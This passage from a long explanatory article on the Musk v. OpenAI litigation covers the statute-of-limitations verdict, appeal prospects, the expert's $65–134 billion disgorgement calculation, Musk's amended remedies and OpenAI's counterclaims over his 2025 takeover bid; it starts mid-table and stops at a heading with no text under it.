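| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for the trust claim |
| 14 November 2021 | Cutoff for the claim against Microsoft |
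| 5 August 2022 | Cutoff for unjust enrichment |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues in state court |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Neither side relied on anything Musk did or learned between the first and last cutoffs, so it made little practical difference that one claim had a shorter time limit than the others. Only ChatGPT's release and the 2023 deal came after all three cutoffs. ChatGPT's release did not affect what Musk knew about OpenAI's legal form, though it helped the defendants argue that he sued because OpenAI had become successful. His argument that he sued in time therefore depended on the 2023 deal.

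### Musk's three phases of belief

By Musk's account, he trusted his OpenAI co-founders until 2017, when he felt he was being tricked and began to suspect that they wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity".

In the second phase, reassurances overcame Musk's doubts. He testified before trial that he agreed to keep paying once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". The capped-profit company did not trouble him because he thought it did not violate the nonprofit's goal. After he complained in September 2020, Altman texted him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit, according to Subburam's summary of the testimony.

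The third phase began with Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, which convinced Musk that the defendants had taken the charity. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the deal was a "horse of a different color".

This account combines the argument that no breach was complete until 2023 with the argument that a breach happened earlier but Musk could not have known about it. The first argument requires the 2019 and 2021 deals to have been harmless, while the second works best if they were harmful. Musk says OpenAI hid the size of the profit cap and the transfer of almost all staff and technology to the new company, and both date from the time of the first deal. Molo could put both arguments to the jury, but each made the other less convincing.

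OpenAI answered that Musk's suspicions in 2017 were enough to start the limitations period, and that he knew the essential facts by 2019 at the latest. He had received the term sheet and the draft announcement, and had asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI argued that this request showed he understood the arrangement well enough to protect himself from it. For unjust enrichment, OpenAI also argued that the period began no later than Musk's last payment in September 2020, and so ended by September 2022, almost two years before he sued.

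The 2020 message is stronger evidence against Musk than any of this. More than ten months before the earliest cutoff, he complained publicly that OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft seemed "the opposite of open". He was describing a breach of the open-source term he said he had attached to his gifts. Altman's reply that OpenAI remained a nonprofit did not answer that complaint. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly brought up Musk's message.

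The defendants denied wrongdoing, but they also had to argue that Musk had known about the alleged wrong for years. These positions are compatible because a time limit applies to a claim whether or not the claim would have succeeded.

Gonzalez Rogers had declined to decide before trial whether Musk sued too late. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late, but did not argue this about the trust claim. She found real disputes about when Musk should have discovered the facts, since Altman had told him about the capped-profit company but apparently not how high the cap was. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

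### Three weeks and two answers

According to Berg (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*, Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the judge's proposal on 16 April 2026 to try liability before remedies and to use an advisory jury for liability. The jury was advisory because the claims were mainly equitable, a type that judges traditionally decided alone. The judge did not need a jury to rule on Musk's requests to enforce a trust and take away unfair gains.

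Jury selection began on 27 April. Nine jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, and closing arguments ended on 14 May. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the questions about timing came first on the verdict form and that the jurors' answers could make the remaining questions unnecessary.

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and had a unanimous verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had already started hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, and Musk's damages expert had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted.

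Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jury did not get past the first question. Chakraborty describes a completed form with two answers. The jurors answered "yes" to question 1, whether the trust claim was too late. Following the form's instructions, they went to question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. After answering "yes" again, they had to skip the remaining questions.

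The jurors deliberated for under two hours after three weeks of evidence, which suggests that they did not find the timing difficult. But the verdict form also let them decide a hard case quickly, so their speed is weak evidence of what they thought about the other issues.

The judge adopted the verdict from the bench and issued a written order on 20 May. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

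### What the verdict settles

The jury found that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue on both claims before their cutoffs. Michigan Public took the verdict to mean that the jurors thought he had noticed the conduct more than three years before he sued. They may have thought so, but the instructions did not require it. A juror could believe that Musk was honestly reassured until 2023 and still answer "yes" if the juror thought a reasonable person in his position would have looked further.

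Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors had found the suit an "after-the-fact contrivance", according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). He told other reporters that Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. These statements went beyond the verdict form, which had no question about why Musk had waited.

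The verdict also leaves open whether Musk's gifts created a trust and whether anyone breached it. The jurors did not reach two defences that concerned Musk's own conduct, unclean hands and laches. Laches defeats a claim when an unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. It has no fixed time limit, so OpenAI could have used it even if the jurors had found the suit in time.

Microsoft won without the jurors deciding whether the claim against it came too late, because the verdict form made that claim depend on the trust claim. The result would probably have been the same if they had decided. Musk had already complained about Microsoft in public, so jurors who thought he should have known of a breach before August 2021 would have found it hard to say that he could not have known of Microsoft's part in it by November 2021, the cutoff for that claim.

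### Was it a technicality?

According to De Vynck's *All of Musk's claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial*, Musk wrote on X that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. Molo called the time limit a technical defence. Savitt replied that the decision was "substantive" because it meant Musk had held back claims he could have brought.

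The discovery rule largely answers Musk's objection. The limitations period does not start while a charity's leaders successfully hide what they have done, so secrecy would have preserved Musk's claim. But OpenAI had publicly announced its business arm, and Altman had sent Musk the announcement in advance.

Musk's argument is stronger for the details that OpenAI did not announce. A donor could know that a charity had set up a business with capped profits without knowing that the cap exceeded $250 billion. But the rule depends on whether a claimant had reason to investigate, and Musk, a co-founder who was still paying OpenAI's rent, was well placed to do so. Zilis, who worked for him, joined the board in 2020. She had a duty of confidentiality to OpenAI, and a court might not treat her knowledge as his, but he could at least have asked Altman how the cap worked.

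In the same post, Musk accused the judge of using the jury as a "fig leaf". He had agreed to an advisory jury a month earlier, and she had said throughout that she would accept its verdict. The claims also allowed her to decide the case without a jury.

### Has Musk appealed?

Musk's lawyers promised an appeal on the day of the verdict, but Musk could not simply file one because the case was not over. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before Gonzalez Rogers, and federal courts prefer a single appeal after one final judgment. Otherwise, as EPIC, a US privacy group, explains in its account of a case against Meta, parties could prolong a lawsuit indefinitely by appealing each ruling.

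As an exception, Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge enter a separate final judgment on some of the claims if she expressly finds "no just reason for delay". CounselStack's *Wehner v. Genentech* (2022) reproduces a ruling in which the court notes that no party is entitled to such a judgment, and that the Ninth Circuit, which would hear Musk's appeal, has cautioned against entering one except in unusual circumstances.

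On 19 May Musk asked for such a judgment, arguing that the charity claims were independent enough of the antitrust claims for the Ninth Circuit to review them at once. The two sets of claims have different legal elements, and the antitrust claims could take years to resolve. But OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are central to both, which gives the judge a reason to wait. Her mediation order of 1 July also covers every claim without a final judgment, so the parties can still negotiate over the charity claims while they lack one.

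According to Mondaq, she had not granted the request by mid-August, and Musk had filed no notice of appeal. International Business Times Australia describes an appeal already before the Ninth Circuit, but that is xAI's appeal in its trade-secret case. The Decoder (2026) reports only that Musk announced he would appeal, although its headline describes him as appealing. The losing party normally has 30 days to file a notice of appeal after a judge enters a separate judgment.

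An appeal on the facts would be difficult because appeals courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict that Musk faced this obstacle. The advisory jury's verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Poritz, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would instead review the judge's own findings, and if it thought her order explained them too briefly, it could send the case back for a fuller explanation.

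Musk's chances are better on questions of law, which appeals courts decide afresh. He could raise one such question using *Aryeh v. Canon*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision that Gonzalez Rogers cited for the discovery rule. The court let a customer sue over recent overcharges on leased copiers, although he had known about earlier ones for years, because each new charge could start its own limitations period. Musk could argue that the 2023 deal was also a new breach, whatever he knew in 2020. OpenAI could answer that the deal was a later step in a change it had announced in 2019, and that the limitations period for a single breach does not restart each time its effects grow.

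## How the claim of up to $150 billion was calculated

Musk lost because he sued too late, so no court ruled on how much he could have recovered. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and in January 2026 he asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. The top figure is about 3,500 times his gift. He arrived at it by claiming a share of the defendants' gains instead of the amount he had lost.

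### Damages and disgorgement

Damages compensate a claimant for a loss, while disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over a gain, even one far larger than the loss. Suppose a trustee takes $10,000 from a trust and buys shares that grow to be worth $1 million. Damages would be $10,000 plus interest, but under disgorgement the trustee could have to hand over the whole $1 million. Otherwise a trustee could risk other people's money, repay the original amount and keep the profit.

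Musk's own loss was at most the $38 million he gave, plus interest. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) quoted his lawyers' argument that repaying this "would not compensate Musk for the distinct harm" OpenAI caused by using his gifts without his authority.

Disgorgement is limited to "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong", the standard definition that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited in Pretrial Order No. 2. If the trustee had bought the shares with $10,000 of the trust's money and $90,000 of his own, only about a tenth of the profit would be attributable to the trust. OpenAI's gains came from many donors, investors and employees, so the size of Musk's claim depended almost entirely on how much of those gains a court would attribute to him.

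### From $500 billion to $65.5 billion

Musk's lawyers hired C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist with a venture capital firm of his own. His calculation for OpenAI had three steps:

1. Take the value of OpenAI's for-profit business.
2. Multiply it by the nonprofit's share of that business.
3. Multiply the result by the part of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions, which Wazzan put at 50 to 75 percent.

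Wazzan started with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation from the autumn of 2025. The nonprofit held about 26.2 percent of the business, a stake worth about $131 billion. He credited Musk with 50 to 75 percent of that value, or $65.5 billion to $98.25 billion. The lower figure is the bottom of the range Musk claimed from OpenAI.

The top of Musk's range was higher still, at $109.43 billion. If that was 75 percent of the nonprofit's stake, the stake was worth about $146 billion, so Wazzan appears to have used both a higher value for the stake and a higher percentage for Musk in the high estimate.

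For Microsoft, Wazzan took the value of its share of the business and multiplied it by the same 26.2 percent and the same 50 to 75 percent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) gives the ranges from Musk's January filing:

| Defendant | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
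| Both | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

The filing named no sum for Altman or Brockman.

In May, Ruwitch and Fortune (2026) both reported the claim as $150 billion, about $15 billion more than the sum of Wazzan's figures. By then, the defence valued the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion. Three quarters of that is $150 billion, but this may be a coincidence.

### Where the 50 to 75 percent came from

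Wazzan based his estimate on Musk's share of the early money, an ownership table from 2017, Musk's stake in xAI, and his non-financial help. Musk's percentage of the donations matters more than the amount he gave. If he had given a tenth as much to a laboratory with a tenth of the donations, the same method would have produced the same claim.

Musk supplied roughly 60 percent of the nonprofit's seed funding, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI*, but only a little over a quarter of all the donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. Wazzan treated the money that arrived before Musk left the board in 2018 as more important, because OpenAI was not yet established. That is plausible for a start-up, but when the defendants' lawyers asked him when OpenAI had become established, he said it was "sort of a continuum".

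The ownership table, or cap table, set out who would own what in the for-profit company that the founders discussed in 2017. *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* (Belanger, 2026) puts Musk's share at 51.2 percent. The founders never agreed to the table. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2026), which Microsoft joined, the table also assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company, but he never did. Musk's lawyers replied that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed the table and that it assumed investments by the other founders too. Even so, it shows what Musk might have received for future money and work, and gives little indication of the value of his past gifts.

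Musk's xAI stake is weaker evidence. Wazzan noted that Musk tends to own a large part of the companies he helps to found and listed five, but used only xAI, where the stake was largest. Musk's lawyers defended the choice by saying that xAI, unlike Tesla, for example, is an AI start-up. Under questioning, Wazzan did not know how much money Musk had put into xAI or whether Musk had an executive role there.

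Musk's non-financial help included recruiting, introductions, advice and his reputation. He testified that OpenAI "would not exist" without him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He may be right, but the same could be true of Sutskever or Microsoft's computers. If several contributors were each indispensable, each could use this argument to claim OpenAI's whole value, so it cannot determine anyone's share.

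Wazzan did not weight the four factors. When a lawyer asked how much of the 50 to 75 percent came from Musk's donations and how much from his other help, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it."

### Later staff, capital and computing power

The defendants' main objection was that Wazzan had ignored everyone else who built OpenAI. He testified that he had not calculated the contributions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees, and that these people "would reside in the piece that's left over". He credited Musk with recruiting Sutskever and another researcher, Durk Kingma, but did not know who Kingma was. He also could not say whether Sutskever's work was worth more to OpenAI than Musk's recruitment of him.

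Musk's lawyers had a partial answer to the complaint that Wazzan gave Musk credit for all of OpenAI. Wazzan had removed the shares held by employees and investors at the second step, before he applied Musk's percentage to the nonprofit's remaining share. But the nonprofit's 26.2 percent is worth $131 billion only because other people's money, computers and work made the whole business worth $500 billion. Wazzan also acknowledged that employees had added to the nonprofit's value before the for-profit existed, and he had not calculated how much.

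OpenAI's lawyers made the more basic objection that a donor to a nonprofit does not buy a share of it. Their motion accused Wazzan of turning gifts into an imaginary ownership stake (Washington Examiner, *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). This objection does not rule out disgorgement in principle, since the trustee in the example owes the profit to people who never bought his shares. But it is a good reason to distrust Wazzan's method, because the cap table and the xAI stake measure what an owner might bargain for.

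Wazzan's method was least convincing for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested hundreds of times as much as Musk gave, yet Wazzan attributed the same share of its gains to Musk as he did of the nonprofit's. He did not examine what Microsoft had done, because he assumed it was liable. Musk's lawyers contended before trial that all of Microsoft's investments had harmed him, but Musk testified that he objected only to the 2023 deal, which would have given the judge a reason to exclude the gains from the earlier ones.

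The defendants also accused Wazzan of double counting. They argued that if his three steps had already captured the whole wrongful gain from Musk's contributions, the Microsoft figure included part of it again. They added that he never explained why he took 26.2 percent of Microsoft's share. He may have reasoned that if Microsoft returned its gain to the business, the nonprofit would own 26.2 percent of it. If so, the two sums come from different assets and do not overlap. The judge left the question for after the trial but warned that "Musk cannot double recover."

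### Why the judge let the jury hear it

At a hearing on 13 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said jurors would understand that Wazzan was "pulling these numbers out of the air". When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50 to 75 percent, she interrupted with "or 2%", according to The Information's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk*. The claim depended heavily on this third step, so the table below applies different percentages to the same $131 billion stake.

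| Share credited to Musk | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | Wazzan's high estimate | $98.25 billion |
| 50 percent | Wazzan's low estimate | $65.5 billion |
| About 29 percent | Musk's share of all donations, 2016 to 2020 | About $37 billion |
| 2 percent | The judge's remark | $2.62 billion |

Even at 2 percent, Musk would have been claiming about 70 times what he gave.

She still admitted the testimony. The federal rule on expert witnesses required her to decide whether Wazzan's method was reliable enough for a jury to consider, but she did not have to agree with his conclusion. In her order of 25 March, she found that he had explained why each factor mattered and had drawn on financial literature and his experience with start-ups. She accepted the method's novelty because the facts were also unusual. Whether he had picked convenient factors affected how much weight to give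 his evidence, not whether to admit it.

She also rejected the complaint that he had assumed the defendants were liable. A damages expert may assume liability, since other witnesses have to prove the wrongdoing and its effects. Jurors could accept part of his estimate or none of it.

Those reasons are conventional, but her answer to the complaint about other contributors is less satisfying. She wrote that the record contradicted the complaint, and cited passages of Wazzan's report. Musk's lawyers had pointed to Wazzan's comparison of donations, but Wazzan admitted in his deposition that he had not valued anyone else's work.

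Excluding Wazzan would also have left Musk with no evidence of damages. If that happened, the judge said, "This trial is done" (PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*). Letting him testify carried little risk, since she expected to set the amount herself. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reports that she said the jury's view of damages would likely be only advisory and found his report "not particularly persuasive".

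### Musk gives up the money

In January Musk sought the money for himself. Wazzan testified that if the court adopted his analysis, some of the nonprofit's economic interests would transfer to Musk. The lawsuit, which was meant to protect the charity, would thus have given half or more of the charity's main asset to the owner of a competitor.

On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any remedy that would benefit him personally. He asked for five orders instead:

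- a permanent injunction making OpenAI honour its founding commitments to safety and open research, with the court supervising future products, fundraising and transactions that affected them;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit;
- the surrender to the charity of the shares and other personal benefits that the two men had gained from the for-profit business;
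- the return to the charity of all other wrongful gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation.

Musk called the reversal the most fundamental of these. His lawyer Marc Toberoff told the press that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself".

OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush". Its lawyers pointed out that on 13 March the judge had asked whether Musk was seeking the same remedy on every claim, and his counsel had said yes. They also argued that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit belongs to the nonprofit, and that the judge had already ruled Musk could not sue on its behalf. Musk relied on a California statute that lets a person with standing ask a court to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. If he had standing as a donor, he has a fair argument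 under that wording.

OpenAI's objection to the arithmetic is harder to answer. Wazzan had testified that all of the wrongful gain he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had not calculated one for any other OpenAI defendant. The $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion was therefore part of what the charity already owned, so ordering OpenAI to pay it to the charity would have changed nothing. Of the amounts Wazzan calculated, only the $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft could have gone to the nonprofit. Musk was also asking for Brockman's stake of about $30 billion, but Wazzan had not calculated how much of it was wrongful. Even so, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported a claim of as much as $134 billion for the charity.

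The requests to remove Altman and undo the restructuring had other problems. OpenAI cited a California statute that allows only a fellow director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal. California's attorney general had brought both of the removal cases in Musk's notice. Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring when OpenAI disclosed the terms in September 2025. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier transactions, not the 2025 one.

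The judge did not rule on any of these requests, because the verdict left nobody liable and she had no basis for ordering a remedy. If an appeal revived the charity claims, she would have to return to the requests, and each new investor who had bought shares in the meantime would make the restructuring harder to undo.

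## When a lawsuit is used against a competitor

If Musk had won everything he asked for in April 2026, OpenAI would have lost its chief executive, its president and its new corporate form, and xAI would have faced a weaker competitor. OpenAI has argued since April 2025 that the purpose of the suit was to weaken a competitor. It has countersued Musk and xAI over what it calls a campaign of harassment.

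Musk's motive alone cannot show that he abused the courts. Companies often sue rivals partly to hold them back, and a rival may be the only one with enough money and interest to bring a valid claim. If a baker proves that a competing shop sells underweight loaves, what he hoped to gain doesn't change that fact.

### When a suit is a sham

American law protects people who petition the government, including by filing lawsuits. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, a company is generally not liable for suing a competitor or lobbying officials against it, even if it hopes to harm the competitor.

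Sham suits are the exception, and the Supreme Court defined them in 1993. Columbia Pictures and other film studios had sued a resort hotel for renting videodiscs to its guests and lost, and the hotel argued that they had sued to suppress competition. The Court held that a suit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. A judge may consider the plaintiff's motive only if the suit meets that test, and the question is then whether the plaintiff meant to hurt a competitor through the burden of the litigation itself. The studios had reasonable grounds for their suit, so their motive did not matter.

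When someone files a long series of suits, the Ninth Circuit applies a looser test and asks whether they filed them without regard to merit. In 1994 it rejected that claim against unions that had succeeded in 15 of 29 actions.

A defendant who wins can also sue for malicious prosecution, but must show that the plaintiff acted with malice and without reasonable grounds. In California the win must also reflect the merits of the case, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that a win on a time limit does not. The May 2026 verdict rested on a time limit, so it would be of little use to OpenAI in such a suit.

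Musk's charity claims were not a sham under the 1993 test. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the central question a toss-up and stressed the public interest at stake, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and she later sent the claims to a jury. His other claims were weaker. She dismissed the racketeering claims for good, and before the trial she rejected his claim that Microsoft unjustly enriched itself at his expense, as Bloomberg Government reported. Adding weak claims to a reasonable one still costs the other side money, but it does not make the whole suit a sham.

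OpenAI has a better case for calling xAI's trade-secret suit baseless, since Judge Lin dismissed it twice. When OpenAI asked for its legal costs, it wrote that xAI had "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later", according to Blumberg in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

### What OpenAI alleges

The counterclaims rely on two parts of California law. The unfair competition statute forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second claim, interference with prospective economic advantage, requires OpenAI to show that it had relationships likely to benefit it, that Musk knew of them, and that he disrupted them by a wrongful act. OpenAI's argument has three premises:

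1. Musk has run a campaign against OpenAI through press attacks, a demand for its records, and lawsuits.
2. In February 2025 he and xAI made a takeover bid that they did not mean.
3. The bid harmed OpenAI.

OpenAI bases both its unfair competition claim and its interference claim on Musk's bid, and uses the rest of his campaign to show a pattern and to justify an injunction. The interference claim also depends on the unfair competition claim, because California requires the act to be wrongful for some reason other than the interference itself, and unfair competition is the only such wrong that OpenAI names. If the bid was lawful under the unfair competition statute, both claims fail.

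Musk and xAI disputed all three premises in their August 2026 answer. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk responded to 127 allegations, denying, for example, that he had been "incensed" when he broke with the other founders.

### The alleged campaign

OpenAI says Musk's campaign against it began in March 2023, when he incorporated xAI in Nevada without announcing it. Days later he signed the public letter calling for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI alleges that a pause would have stalled it while Musk caught up. The timing gives the allegation some support, but the letter was addressed to every laboratory, thousands of other people signed it, and the laboratories did not pause.

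The demand for records is better evidence. A few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer asked OpenAI for confidential documents, presenting Musk as a former donor and director who worried about Microsoft's influence. According to OpenAI, the lawyer did not mention xAI and warned that OpenAI would "regret this conversation" when it asked for customary limits on how Musk could use the documents. Two weeks after getting access, Musk criticised the Microsoft partnership on national television. He did not announce xAI until July. If this account is right, OpenAI gave Musk confidential documents without knowing that he was a competitor.

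The other incidents are less damaging:

- In November 2023, on the day OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Musk shared a letter that claimed to come from unhappy OpenAI employees and wrote that its concerns seemed "worth investigating". OpenAI calls the letter a hoax. But the sworn testimony of Toner and Murati has since raised similar concerns about Altman's honesty.
- Musk wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to make the nonprofit auction its assets.
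- In January 2025 he encouraged investors not to back Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. An investor may say that a project is a bad bet, unless he lies about it.

In May 2025, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims. He argued that Noerr-Pennington and California's litigation privilege, which protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit, covered his letters to officials and opposing lawyers, according to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). This is a good answer to much of the first premise, because writing to an attorney general is clearly petitioning.

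The litigation privilege is a weaker defense of Musk's bid for OpenAI, because he had also promoted the bid in the press. In August 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that this publicity was too far removed from courthouse advocacy for the privilege to cover it, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reports that she called OpenAI's counterclaims "sufficient" to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so she was not deciding whether the bid was a sham.

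### The takeover bid

On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent offering $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the business. The bidders were xAI and a group of investment firms, including Baron Capital Group, Valor Management and Atreides Management. The letter did not name all the investors. Toberoff said the group would match or exceed any higher bid.

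OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid four days later and said the company was not for sale, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Countersues Elon Musk*. A high price did not oblige the board to accept, because directors of a nonprofit have to consider whether a sale would serve its purpose. They had good reason to doubt that selling to a competitor who was suing OpenAI would.

OpenAI gives several reasons for thinking Musk never meant to buy. The bid letter arrived six days after the hearing on his injunction request, before the judge had ruled, and his lawyer gave it to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. It contained no proof of financing. It based the price partly on OpenAI's financial "projections", which OpenAI says it had never shown to the bidders, and none of the bidders had examined the business. Within days Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI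 abandoned its plan to restructure.

One of the bidders, Ron Baron, a long-standing investor in Musk's companies, said on CNBC that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. He suggested that the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. If he meant the compulsory disclosure of evidence in a lawsuit, his remark supports OpenAI's reading. But he may have meant only that buyers need to see a company's private accounts before they complete a purchase.

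OpenAI's weakest claim is that the price was a joke. The company connects the figure with 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. Musk has taken names for SpaceX vessels from Banks's books. The number in the letter was 97.375, which matches the character's name only after rounding.

Musk's side maintains that the offer was serious. A filing OpenAI made in August 2025, while seeking documents from Meta, provides some support for this. According to the filing, Musk had named Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as someone with whom he discussed the bid and possible financing. Zuckerberg did not join, but Musk would have had little reason to seek financing if he only wanted publicity. The price was also reasonable, since eight months after the bid OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the restructured company at about $130 billion.

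Musk may also have wanted both to buy OpenAI if the board agreed and to make the restructuring more expensive if it refused. An offer made partly to drive up the price would still be genuine if Musk could and would have paid had the board accepted. Signed funding commitments, drafts of a purchase agreement, or messages among the investors about how they would run OpenAI would help him. Messages about disrupting OpenAI's fundraising, with no plan for paying, would help OpenAI. The counterclaims, filed two months after the refusal, mention no improved offer.

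OpenAI's own account weakens its claim that the bid was fraudulent. It says Musk deceived the public about his intentions, but also that commentators recognised the sham and that OpenAI itself saw through the bid. Musk called the logic of the fraud theory "circular", according to Mealey's' *Musk* (2025). OpenAI can still argue that the bid was unfair, even if it was not deceptive, because it was meant to weaken a competitor.

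### Did the bid do harm?

OpenAI's clearest loss is what it spent responding to the bid. The board commissioned legal and financial analyses and asked senior employees for briefings. The filing is more tentative about investors, employees and customers. It alleges that the bid made these relationships costlier to maintain, but only that it "may ultimately" raise the cost of capital.

Later events make it harder for OpenAI to prove that Musk's bid harmed it. OpenAI had to complete its reorganisation by the end of 2025 or risk losing up to $10 billion in funding, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks*. It finished in October. When the jury returned its verdict in May 2026, the company was worth about $852 billion, according to Law360. OpenAI might have done better without the bid, but to prove that, it would need evidence from a particular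 investor or employee who hesitated because of it.

OpenAI also complains that the bid put an artificial floor under the value of the nonprofit's assets. Engadget reported Toberoff's reply that it was telling for OpenAI to treat paying a fair price for the assets as interference with its plans. He has a point, because the nonprofit is one of the three OpenAI entities bringing the counterclaims, and a charity about to exchange its assets for shares usually benefits from a high valuation, at the expense of the investors and employees who would share the rest. This argument fails if Musk would never have paid, since a bid with no money behind it is weak evidence of what the assets are worth.

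The law also limits what OpenAI can recover. Under the unfair competition statute, private parties can get an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money the defendant took from them. OpenAI's money went to its advisers, not to Musk, so restitution seems to offer it little. OpenAI would need to win the interference claim to get damages, including the punitive damages it has asked for. An injunction would have to be narrow, because a judge probably could not forbid Musk from suing OpenAI or complaining to regulators.

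### Unclean hands and xAI

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI also featured in the unclean hands defence against his claims. This defence comes from equity, the branch of law that also governs trusts, and allows a court to refuse relief to a claimant whose misconduct is connected to the claim. A donor who cheated on his taxes, for example, could still ask a court to enforce a trust.

OpenAI told the jury that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival, according to Law360. It also argued that he had done the things he was criticising, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleges that in 2017 he had its engineers lent to Tesla to teach staff there, then hired one of them. If he did this against OpenAI's interests while on its board, he wronged OpenAI, but that has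 little to do with whether OpenAI later kept to its charitable purpose. Musk's own plan for a for-profit company is more relevant to that question, though he discussed it openly with the other founders, and proposing a change is not the same as making it in breach of a trust.

By the time of the trial, Musk was asking for the money to go to the nonprofit, so refusing relief because of his conduct would also have denied the charity that money. The jurors did not have to consider any of this because they found that the claims had been filed too late.

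Musk had tried to keep xAI, its chatbot Grok and the February 2025 bid out of the trial, arguing that they were irrelevant and would prejudice the jury. In a March 2026 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mostly refused. She found his involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly its corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. Musk had set xAI up as a for-profit public benefit corporation, the form he wanted the court to undo at OpenAI. She also allowed evidence of his political activities to the extent that he had used political power to harm competitors, and mentioned Stargate. But she would not allow a trial within the trial about xAI's articles of incorporation.

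Her reasoning shows when a plaintiff's motive is properly relevant. Musk's account of his donations rested largely on his word, so jurors deciding whether to believe him were entitled to know what he stood to gain, although his motive could not make the account false.

Musk has now raised unclean hands himself, in his answer to the counterclaims. He accuses OpenAI, Altman and the other defendants of "inequitable conduct that violates conscience and good faith", according to MLex. He too will have to connect the misconduct to the dispute. If he can show that OpenAI's leaders were undervaluing the charity's assets when he made the bid, the connection is close. Because time limits generally bar claims but not defences, he might also be able to argue that OpenAI betrayed its mission, a question the jury did not reach, though only to defeat the counterclaims.

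### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

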